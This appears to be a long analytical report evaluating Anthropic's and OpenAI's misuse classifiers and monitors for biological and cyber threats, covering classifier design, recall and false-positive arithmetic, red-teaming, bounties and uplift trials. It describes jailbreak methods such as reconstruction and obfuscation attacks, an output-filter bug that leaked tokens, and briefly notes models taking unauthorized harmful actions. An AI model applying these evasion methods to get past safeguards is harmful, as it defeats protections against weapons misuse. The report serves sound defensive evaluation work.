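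The assumption may also weaken as models improve. A more capable model might make fewer errors in a first plan, and an agent that carries out many steps from one instruction could reduce the number of queries a person needs. Anthropic lists the length of access required among the assumptions it monitors, and in 2025 it promised to investigate within 30 days if it learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument. Anthropic (2026) included biological misuse among the seven kinds of harmful activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and such cases could eventually show whether people return repeatedly or get what they need in one session.

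It seems reasonable to assume that a novice using a 2025 model needs persistent guidance, though nobody has tested this directly. The assumption is harder to defend for experts, who may need help with only a few difficult steps.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cover now

Anthropic's classifier guards covered only biological weapons at first. By February 2026, the company assessed chemical and biological weapons together but prioritized biological threats that could cause a pandemic. It reasoned that a chemical catastrophe would probably require many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities a chance to intervene. All eight test questions in its jailbreak bounty were about biology.

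At that point, Anthropic had not extended the guards to every use that might contribute to novel weapons. It worried that doing so would obstruct useful life sciences research, and it was not sure that any way of making this risk very low would do society more good than harm. Anthropic has kept the distinction between known and novel weapons for later models. It treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons but not novel ones, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

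Claude Fable 5 has much broader classifiers. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, then narrowed the classifier in August (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In its tests, the change reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. When the classifier fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable in biology. The classifier still fires on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

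Anthropic now has different attackers in mind as well. Its explanation of Fable 5's safeguards refers to sophisticated actors who can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and to states that probably maintain weapons programs. These attackers may need far less guidance than a novice. Blocking most of a subject is a reasonable response, because disguising a request as legitimate virology does not help if the classifier blocks legitimate virology too.

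The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, questions why Fable 5 needs broader classifiers than Opus 5, since Opus 5 appears slightly better at virology than Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5. Anthropic attributes the different treatment to other weaknesses in Opus 5, such as wasting effort on checking its own work and misjudging the scope of a task. If those weaknesses matter less than Anthropic thinks, sending a dual-use request to Opus 5 removes less risk than the breadth of Fable's classifier suggests.

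Classifiers should also be credited only for the traffic they screen. Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and outside vendors had vetted them, often without screening that could stop even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that after the company found the gap, it retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

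### How biology differs from cyber

OpenAI's biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent cover two pathways. In the first, the model helps novices acquire or create known biological threats and use them, which is the danger that defines the High threshold. In the second, it helps experts do the same. The threshold did not include the second pathway, but outside specialists had raised it, and OpenAI addressed it before launch.

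OpenAI sorted biological content into three main levels. The most serious is help with weaponization, which has hardly any legitimate use. Next is high-risk dual-use help, practical assistance that could serve either medicine or a weapon. The lowest level covers general scientific explanations. With these levels, a classifier can rely mostly on content and block detailed dual-use help for ordinary users without having to determine their intent. OpenAI's planned program for vetted researchers would permit such help but still block help with weaponization.

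OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-6 Astra also cover two pathways, but only one involves a malicious user. In the other, the model itself may take unauthorized actions that cause harm. This can happen without a jailbreak, even when the user's request is innocent. OpenAI therefore uses a separate set of classifiers to check the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that appears unauthorized. High recall on harmful requests is not evidence that these classifiers work.

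Malicious users are also harder to identify in cybersecurity. A security tester hired by a bank to break into its network may ask the same questions as a criminal. Anthropic writes that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization. The classifier often cannot determine either from the text, and a criminal can claim to have permission.

For Fable 5, Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It aims to block the first two, which include writing ransomware and developing exploits, even though high-risk dual use requests are part of security professionals' daily work. It also blocks much of the third as a "safety margin", accepting more false positives to miss fewer dangerous requests. These classifiers do not cover fraud that does not involve malware.

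Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and to allow easier searches because they help defenders. The classifier must therefore estimate how hard a flaw is to find, and the right decision on the same exchange can change when a competitor releases a better model.

Biology has similar ambiguities. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. But a developer can block much of advanced biology and still serve most of its users, whereas security questions come up throughout ordinary software work. OpenAI partly addresses this by using account information. With Astra, it refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk and gives its monitors more context for those users.

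The focus on universal jailbreaks also fits cyber less well, because an attacker can need only one good answer. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks treats breadth as only one of four factors. The company can raise the rating because of a single output, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow or unreliable.

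## How the classifiers work and how much they block in automated tests

After a developer decides what to block, it has to train a classifier to recognize that content. Few people have asked a chatbot for serious help with a biological weapon, so most of the training data has to be synthetic.

### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples that a language model generates from rules written in ordinary language. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call these rules a constitution, which lists categories of harmful and harmless content. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up production. The harmless ones include high-school chemistry, the properties of household chemicals and lists of common medications. Each training example is labelled either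 harmful or harmless, so Anthropic has to decide where borderline topics belong when it writes the categories. The researchers found the harmless list essential for keeping the classifier from refusing too much.

A helpful-only model then writes requests that span the categories, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes the helpful-only model's accidental refusals. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. They also give the helpful-only model descriptions of jailbreak techniques and ask it to invent new attacks, including long ones over several messages. Finally, they add harmless exchanges collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

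Anthropic uses this material to fine-tune two language models. One checks the user's input and learns to block harmful requests. It also learns to block attempts to agree on a secret code with the assistant, because a classifier that checks only the reply might miss encoded harmful content.

The other model checks the output. Users see a reply as the assistant writes it, so this classifier can't wait until the reply is complete. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold. Training penalizes the difference between each token's estimate and the correct label for the whole reply. At first, each estimate counts separately, which keeps the learning stable. Training then gradually shifts toward using the highest estimate so far, because in use a single high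 estimate ends the reply.

### What the first version blocked

Sharma and colleagues designed the prototype to put resisting human attackers ahead of almost everything else. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict for a commercial product.

They then built a more practical version from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a much longer list of harmless topics. To test it, they combined jailbreak techniques into thousands of attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The main result comes from 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' augmented training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of these attempts with trained refusals alone and more than 95% with the classifiers.

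On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The 95% figure may be slightly too high. The researchers set the blocking thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives. They also counted an attack as successful only if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in typical helpful-only answers, so an answer that covered fewer counted as a successful defense.

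When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader CBRN constitution, the false positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%, more than four times the increase they had measured for chemical weapons alone.

They also measured each part of the system on a sample of prompts from people who had attacked the prototype. A helpful-only model gave harmful answers to about 16% of these prompts. The share was low because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the safeguards. Trained refusals reduced the share only to 14%. The prototype's input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The improved classifiers let through even less, but the attackers had not been targeting them.

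### Constitutional Classifiers++

Because the input and output classifiers each checked only half of the exchange, they could miss harm that was apparent only when the two halves were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two attacks that exploit this. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless text, such as the functions of a computer program, and asks the assistant to assemble and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the assistant replace revealing words with harmless ones, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so someone who hasn't seen the prompt may not realize what the reply is about.

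These attacks make the assistant less capable, by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues infer that attackers could probably find methods that reduce capability less.

To address this, Anthropic built an exchange classifier, which reads the reply as it appears, together with the prompt. Human testers found it harder to beat, but it took about 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers. To reduce compute, Anthropic added a lighter classifier that screens all traffic first and passes about 10% of it to the stronger one. The lighter classifier can tolerate many false alarms because anything it flags is only sent to the stronger classifier for another check.

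They then found that a linear probe needs even less computation. As a language model produces each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. The probability of harm is σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no work. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

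A simple probe makes two kinds of mistake, and the researchers adjusted the training to reduce both. One odd token can produce a high score in a harmless reply, so they average the score over 16 tokens. A harmful reply may also begin with a harmless introduction, which the probe should not learn to treat as suspicious. So they give the most weight in training to the places where the probe's score is highest, and very little to places where the score already indicates no harm.

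The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work had not been used in training. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Some attempts may have produced nothing harmful even without the probe, so it did not necessarily catch 98.6% of harmful answers. The probe nearly matched a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged harmless science questions more often.

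In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran this system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

In the paper's main comparison, the system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the paper's own exchange classifier. It uses about one twenty-ninth as much as the older pair of classifiers. Its refusal rate is 0.05%, compared with 0.38% in 2025, but most of that improvement probably came from different thresholds, training data and ways of measuring rather than from the new design. An older-style system built for comparison refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the final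 system.

### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI's system for ChatGPT agent also uses a fast screen followed by a stronger check, but its first tier is a topical classifier that checks only whether content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model classifies the content under OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats and determines whether the user may see it. The two tiers check user messages, the assistant's calls to external tools and its final answer.

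A topic is easier to recognize than an intention. For example, a question about growing a virus is about biology even if it sounds innocent. The weak point is a request disguised so that it doesn't look like biology, because it would never reach the reasoning model.

With GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), these run on Sol and Terra for higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the text while a separate check examines it, then blocks the reply or lets it continue. The topical classifiers for Sol and Terra now include activation-based ones and an updated version of the older ones. A flag from any of them sends the content to the second tier, which covers cybersecurity as well as biology.

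Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each one. This makes it harder to carry credit over from an earlier release. For GPT-5, OpenAI reused ChatGPT agent's monitors and reprinted the old test results without testing again, but it could not move an activation classifier to a new model this way. For its August 2026 versions of Sol and Luna, OpenAI used the safeguards described in the July card.

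The table gives OpenAI's published results for biology and, where available, cybersecurity. "Safe" is the share of prompts to which the model gave an acceptable answer without any monitor.

| System | Safeguard | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Topical classifier | Examples resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision |
| ChatGPT agent | Reasoning monitor | Jailbreaks that an earlier version missed, and borderline cases | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision |
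| ChatGPT agent | Trained refusals | Prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% safe |
| ChatGPT agent | Trained refusals | High-risk and borderline prompts resembling ordinary traffic | 96.9% safe |
| GPT-5 (thinking model) | Trained refusals | The same two sets | 92.1% and 95.7% safe |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained refusals | Severe and dual-use biology prompts | 94.3% and 91.1% safe |
| GPT-5.6 | Monitoring system, biology | Hard cases from real traffic, investigations and synthetic data | 94.8% recall |
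| GPT-5.6 | Monitoring system, cybersecurity | The same mix of sources | 80.6% recall |

The table is not a reliable measure of progress, because the test sets differ and OpenAI deliberately fills them with hard cases. The reasoning monitor would probably score above 83.8% on plain requests for help with a weapon, but it could score lower against someone who has practiced evading it.

OpenAI does not report the precision of GPT-5.6's monitors, so readers cannot tell how many harmless exchanges they block to reach 94.8%. The company says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models and can interfere with ordinary use. The safeguards still missed about one in five of the harmful cyber examples in the test.

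The refusal figures suggest that the classifiers now have slightly more unsafe output to block. Without them, Sol was a little less safe than GPT-5.5, scoring 94.3% on severe biology prompts, down from 95.8%, and 91.1% on dual-use ones, down from 92.6%. But it was much less likely to refuse harmless questions about advanced biology, and answered 98.9% of them properly, up from 91.7%.

OpenAI has also begun testing the system on threats beyond the High threshold. The safeguards had 93.5% recall on key prompts from red-teamers who attempted six new proxy tasks for creating novel biological threats. OpenAI calls this an early result and is still adding scenarios.

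### How recall combines

The effect of adding a second check depends on whether both checks have to flag an exchange or either one can stop it.

If a topical classifier passes 95% of harmful exchanges to a reasoning monitor, and the monitor flags 85% of those, the system's recall is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. Because the system blocks only what both flag, a second tier of this kind cannot raise recall above that of the first. Its purpose is to save computing power and avoid blocking harmless users. The same calculation with ChatGPT agent's figures gives about 80%. This is a rough guide at best, because the classifier's figure covers biology in general, while the monitor's comes from a deliberately difficult set. The system also checks each turn at several points, so it has more than one chance to catch a harmful exchange.

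Suppose that either safeguard can stop the exchange alone, and that the assistant's trained refusals miss 10% of harmful requests while a separate classifier misses 15%. If the misses are independent, both safeguards fail on 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5%, of harmful requests. But if every request that gets past the refusals also gets past the classifier, both fail on 10%, the same rate as with the refusals alone.

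OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two will tend to fail on different requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on the same attacks, the probe's ranking differed more from a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' rankings differed from each other. Averaging the probe with the small classifier worked better than averaging the two separate classifiers, even though the probe uses almost no extra compute. They used the test data to choose each pair's weights, which may exaggerate the gain, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier.

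OpenAI has some direct evidence from GPT-5. It examined 60 examples of jailbreaks that outside testers had used on the model, ten for each of six techniques. Its monitor would have blocked 58 of them, and OpenAI attributed the other two to grading errors. The two layers therefore rarely failed together in that sample. OpenAI's account suggests that the monitor was not blocking these answers during the test. If so, the testers had no reason to look for prompts that would beat both layers, which a real attacker would do.

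The results for GPT-5.6 are less encouraging. In biology, OpenAI reports recall of 87.7% for prompts, 89.7% for generated replies and 94.8% overall. It does not define "overall", but the figure is higher than the other two, so it probably counts an exchange as caught if either check flags it. If so, overall recall would have been 98.7% (1 − 0.123 × 0.103) had the two checks' misses been independent. The gap is much larger in cybersecurity, where recall is 74.9% for prompts and 79.8% for replies. Independent misses would have given about 95% overall, but OpenAI reports 80.6%, barely more than for replies alone.

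If this reading is right, the two cyber checks miss mostly the same exchanges, perhaps because neither can detect from the text whether the user has permission.

### The dispute over ChatGPT agent

AI Lab Watch criticized OpenAI's evidence for ChatGPT agent soon after the launch. It thought the results, 88% and 97% for refusals and 84% for the monitor, showed moderate robustness, and that sophisticated users might well get past the safeguards more often than the test prompts did. It thought the weakest part of OpenAI's argument was the assumption that users could not jailbreak the system persistently. It also doubted that bans would help much, since people can open more accounts.

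OpenAI argues that no single layer has to be enough. It describes the refusal tests as some of the hardest situations the model could face, and says the other safeguards apply in the remaining 12% or 3% of cases.

The miss rates partly support OpenAI's answer to AI Lab Watch. If refusals miss 12.1% of harmful requests and the monitor's two tiers together miss about 20%, then about 2.4% would get through, assuming the failures are independent. OpenAI published no test of all the layers together on one set of prompts, so that assumption is unverified. Even at 2.4%, a user who kept rewording a request would succeed after about 40 attempts on average, if each attempt were independent. OpenAI's answer therefore depends on its account enforcement.

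The GPT-5.6 card partly closes the gap by reporting end-to-end recall for the monitoring system. A figure that included the model's own refusals would be more useful, since it would show how much harmful content reaches the user.

AI Lab Watch judged OpenAI's work on ChatGPT agent to be similar in quality to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and better than every other AI company's.

### False flags when misuse is rare

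In the homework example, false flags outnumbered true ones by about 21 to 1, and the ratio gets far worse when misuse is rarer. Suppose one request in a million is harmful, and a classifier has 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. In a million requests, it will catch 0.95 harmful ones on average and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, a ratio of roughly 1,000 false flags to each true one. If half of the requests were harmful, as they might be in a test set, 99.9% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

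Precision in a test is therefore a poor guide to precision in use. OpenAI reports 64.7% precision for its reasoning monitor on a set full of dangerous and borderline cases, and the figure for real traffic could be far lower. Anthropic's 0.05% flag rate is 500 flags per million queries. If only one of those queries were harmful, at least 499 of the flags would be mistakes.

The harm from a false flag depends on what happens next. When OpenAI's topical classifier wrongly treats a message as biology, the only result is a second check. When a real-time guard makes the same kind of mistake, a user loses an answer, which is annoying but usually tolerable at these rates. Closing accounts after one flag would mostly punish innocent people, so a developer needs repeated flags or a human review before it does so, and either one gives an attacker more time.

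Average rates also don't show which users are wrongly blocked most often. Anthropic found that one version of its classifiers wrongly flagged 17.9% of the biology questions in GPQA, and that this rose to 21.5% after it retrained the classifiers on new jailbreaks. A biologist could run into several blocks in a day, while someone who uses Claude to plan holidays may never see one. Because biologists make up a small part of all traffic, a developer that reports only the overall rate can make its classifier look as if it barely affects legitimate users.

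### Anthropic's tests before the Opus 4 release

Anthropic tested whether the classifiers it planned to release with Claude Opus 4 recognized a broad range of harmful biology (coverage tests) and whether they still did so when someone tried to hide the harm (robustness tests). In both, an item counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the model's reply.

The classifiers blocked 64.6% of items on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) and 72.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Anthropic did not expect 100% on either, because both tests leave out the most dangerous material to avoid spreading it. WMDP uses related knowledge as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. A classifier that blocked every item would probably also block a lot of legitimate virology.

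This explanation is sensible, but it makes the two scores hard to use. An outsider cannot tell whether 64.6% is too low, too high or about right without knowing which items should have been blocked.

The classifiers blocked 100% of items from Anthropic's internal trial on planning a biological attack. These items are much closer to the threat that worries the company, so the result deserves more weight, but Anthropic does not say how many there were. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3% if there were no misses in 100 independent items, or about 0.3% if there were none in 1,000.

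For the first robustness test, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 prompts. It removed techniques so complicated that even a helpful-only model could not answer the resulting prompts. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of the prompts and missed about 30. The test was narrower than the number of prompts suggests, since all of them were versions of the same 25 questions. The replies also came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than the more capable Opus 4.

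The second robustness test used real attacks from an earlier bug bounty, in which Anthropic paid outsiders to break a prototype. The test included only attacks that had drawn out at least half the detail in a helpful-only model's answer. The earlier system blocked 93.1% of these attacks and the release candidate blocked 98.3%, so the share that got through fell by about three-quarters.

On these attacks, the classifiers Anthropic meant to release were stronger than the ones human testers had attacked at length, even though the earlier ones were larger and blocked more harmless traffic. The comparison somewhat favors the newer system, because the participants had designed their attacks against an early version and nobody had yet tuned an attack to the new one.

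### Attackers who adapt

Classifiers can block 99.7% of prompts and still be vulnerable to a universal jailbreak. Suppose that Anthropic's 10,000 prompts came from 400 techniques, each applied to all 25 questions. If one technique got past the classifiers on every question and the other 399 always failed, the block rate would be 99.75%, but an attacker would need only the one that worked. The same score would be much more reassuring if the misses were spread over many techniques.

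A developer can check for this by reporting results for each technique. Sharma and colleagues did so in part and found that no single technique in their automated test got answers to all ten questions. Anthropic's public safeguards report does not break down its 99.7% figure by technique.

Even a full breakdown by technique covers only techniques people have already thought of. Holding some of them out of the training data is a good precaution because it shows whether the classifier can recognize techniques it wasn't trained on, but the developer still chooses which ones to hold out. An attacker can watch what the system blocks, change the prompt and try again, and doesn't have to tell anyone which attempts succeed.

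OpenAI has tried to automate this kind of search. It spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on one chip, running programs that look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could solve 10.0% of the tasks at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

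This is a harder test than a fixed list of prompts, because the attack was optimized against the system. But the final 0% applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about and had worked to stop. Human testers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing that OpenAI reports, often within hours.

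## What red-teaming, bounties and uplift trials show

Red-teaming is a harder test than any fixed list of prompts because human attackers adapt to what a classifier blocks. Developers mainly want to learn how much time skilled attackers need to find a universal jailbreak and how much of its ability the model keeps when the jailbreak is used.

A developer can report how many hours people of a certain skill searched for a jailbreak without finding one, though this doesn't prove that none exists. The figure depends heavily on whose hours it includes. If 100 people each spend 50 hours on the task and one succeeds, the jailbreak took its finder 50 hours and the group 5,000. The 50-hour figure is a fair guide to how long a gifted attacker needs. The 5,000-hour figure is closer to what someone would have to pay for if they hired attackers without knowing which of them were gifted. Someone who gets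 a copy of the finished jailbreak needs almost no time to use it.

### The invited testers

The first large test took place before Anthropic used its classifiers on a released model. Sharma and colleagues recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. The testers had to find one method that would get the strict prototype to answer ten CBRN questions.

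The researchers had a helpful-only model answer each question and built a scoring rubric from the details that kept recurring. A language model then counted how many of those details a tester's answer contained, and the answer passed if it scored at least half the helpful-only model's average. Testers knew how the system was built. For most of the program, they could also resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed, feedback that real attackers would not get.

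None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answers. Nine contained such answers to more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report had answers to more than five questions, and the best tester got six across all their reports combined.

Anthropic usually describes the testing effort as over 3,000 hours, near the bottom of the estimated range. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate comes from usage logs calibrated against the testers' own accounts of their time, and the researchers warn that this method could make it too high.

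The 183 active testers spent 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours each on average. In Anthropic's later public challenge, nobody answered every question in less than an estimated 33 hours. Many of the invited testers may therefore have stopped before a universal jailbreak became likely, although the challenge used different classifiers and questions, and some invited testers must have worked far longer than average. The same number of hours from a few persistent experts would have been stronger evidence.

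Sharma and colleagues also found that the most successful testers had mostly exploited the grading rubric instead of defeating the classifiers. Very long answers, for instance, could earn points through length alone. The researchers believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than a helpful-only model's, which would mean that the scores understate the protection. But they acknowledge that the rubric did not reliably separate harmless background knowledge from practical help, so the scores could either understate or overstate the protection.

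One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software fault that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. An attacker could have exploited this fault even though the classifier had worked. Cunningham and colleagues also found infrastructure bugs that acted as effective jailbreaks. A developer that tests only whether its classifier flags the right content will miss failures of this kind.

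The researchers used the best tester's record to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder a real project. They assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer to all of them is about 0.6% (0.6^10). The researchers call this calculation illustrative, and its assumptions probably make the classifiers look more effective than they are. Steps differ in difficulty, and only four reports answered the most resistant question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. An attacker who can find the hard steps in a textbook needs the AI model only for the easy ones.

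### The public challenge

Anthropic then opened a similar test to the public, using classifiers trained to block help with chemical weapons. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions and received feedback from the rubric grader. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and four did so on all eight. Each of the four took an estimated 33 hours or more, and the mean was 50 hours.

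A method that had worked on earlier questions rarely worked on the next one without changes. Even people who had answered seven questions needed at least three hours of active work for the last. On the sixth, they went through at least 40 rounds of grader feedback. A novice working alone would have no grader to tell him that an answer still lacked something important, so he might not know when to keep trying.

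Of the 339 participants who got past the first question, four finished, or about 1.2%. The success rate among everyone who tried was lower, because some people failed on the first question. The mean of 50 hours also leaves out the time spent by the 335 who got past the first question but never finished, so the expected time for an average participant to find a universal jailbreak was far more than 50 hours.

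However, 33 hours is less than a full working week, and Anthropic's threat model assumes that attackers have weeks or months. Time alone would not stop someone who has the skill or can hire it. The challenge provides stronger evidence that most people cannot break the safeguards at all, which is still a large improvement on the situation before classifiers.

Anthropic lists several reasons why the result may not carry over to its products. The challenge classifiers covered chemical weapons, whereas those released with Claude Opus 4 covered biology. The production classifiers are also smaller, and Anthropic aimed for a lower false positive rate, which usually lets more harmful content through. Some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, and attackers had little experience with classifiers at the time of the challenge.

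Anthropic gives much less detail about red-teaming of the classifiers it planned to release, and does not publish the number of testers or the hours they spent. The best-documented human test is therefore of a system that Anthropic did not release. In testing the planned classifiers, Anthropic found several methods that could extract information related to its concerns, usually but not always in badly degraded form, and it says it has effective fixes for them.

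### How much detail survived

Anthropic compared answers from the public challenge with those of a helpful-only model. The table gives the score needed to pass each question and the mean rubric scores that Anthropic published. The last column is the jailbreak score divided by the helpful-only score.

| Question | Passing score | Successful jailbreak answers | Helpful-only answers | Jailbreak score as share of helpful-only |
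|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 69% |

Averaged over the eight questions, the jailbreak answers scored about 4.8 points and the helpful-only answers 7.0. This gap of about 30% doesn't show how much useful detail the model loses when jailbroken, because the scores mostly reflect where Anthropic set the pass marks. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, as Anthropic acknowledges, and had no reason to look for a better answer. On six of the eight questions, the jailbreak answers averaged no more than 0.2 points above the pass mark. On question 6 they averaged two points above it, so participants evidently could sometimes get better answers than they needed to pass.

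On question 2, the jailbreak answers averaged 4.8 and the helpful-only answers 4.4, so Anthropic is wrong to describe the helpful-only scores as consistently much higher. The difference doesn't show that the jailbreak improved the model, because the table includes only jailbreak answers that passed, whereas the helpful-only average appears to include every answer, some of which may well have fallen below the pass mark of 4. Counting only passing answers also raises the jailbreak scores on the other questions, though probably by less.

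Even a fair comparison of points would be only a rough guide to danger, because the rubric weights every detail equally. A project could fail for lack of one detail or succeed without several others. A better test is to give people the jailbroken model and see what they can do with it.

### The 24-person uplift trial

Anthropic ran a small trial of this kind, using a jailbreak that an expert red-teamer had developed. It asked 24 people with backgrounds in science or engineering but no experience in biology to write detailed plans for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had the safeguarded model and a tool that ran the jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

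The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the group with the jailbreak and the group with only the internet. It concluded that this jailbreak greatly reduced the model's ability, but warned against assuming that all jailbreaks do.

All participants could spend up to 16 hours on the task, but the jailbreak group had three days instead of two because of early technical problems. If the extra day helped them, their failure to beat the internet group is more striking. But if they lost more than a day's work to the technical problems, the faulty tool explains some of their poor performance. Anthropic says it confirmed that participants could get relevant answers through the tool and helped anyone who reported errors.

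A trial with eight people in each group can reliably detect only very large effects. Researchers often measure the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, which describe how much individual scores vary. With groups this size, a standard comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of 0.8, which researchers conventionally call large. The 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.1 standard deviations on either side of the measured difference. So even if the jailbreak and internet groups had the same average score, the jailbreak could still have helped people considerably.

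The comparison between the jailbreak and helpful-only groups is more informative because the difference was large enough to detect even in a small trial. It is good evidence that people using this jailbreak lost valuable help. But the trial tested only one jailbreak, and adding participants would not have fixed that. Two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 reduced its science score by very different amounts, so another jailbreak might leave much more of the model's ability intact.

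### OpenAI's quizzes for novices

OpenAI tested uplift from ChatGPT agent with more people but less time. The participants were experienced red-teamers without a biosafety background, followed by contractors from other scientific and technical fields. After at least a day to get used to the system, each person took two 60-minute quizzes on making a biological agent, one with ChatGPT agent and one with search engines and other resources but no language model.

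On the quiz about a toxin, people with the agent averaged 50.5%, and those without it 44.7%. On the quiz about a bacterium, the averages were 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without. OpenAI had designed the study to detect an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, which it called large. It then tested whether the effect was larger than that and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Values so close to one mean that the measured effects were well below the benchmark, which is reasonable evidence against a large effect on such a quiz but doesn't rule out a smaller one. If the groups are treated as independent, the published figures are consistent with anything from the agent lowering the average toxin score by about 3 points to raising it by about 15.

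A more serious limitation than the study's size is that nobody took the quiz with a helpful-only model. OpenAI therefore can't tell whether the safeguards prevented uplift or whether the model would have been of little use in an hour even without them. Anthropic's trial was much smaller, but it included a helpful-only group, so it could show that the model provided uplift without safeguards.

OpenAI nevertheless cites its result as evidence that users are unlikely to assemble dangerous knowledge from many answers that each seem harmless. An hour-long quiz is a weak test of that threat, since OpenAI's threat model assumes an attacker would use the system for weeks or months.

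### What a bounty pays for

A bounty keeps people searching for jailbreaks after a release and gives them a reason to report them to the developer. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of its real-time guards, paying more for better and more universal ones. It calculated that someone who earned the maximum after 50 hours would make $520 an hour.

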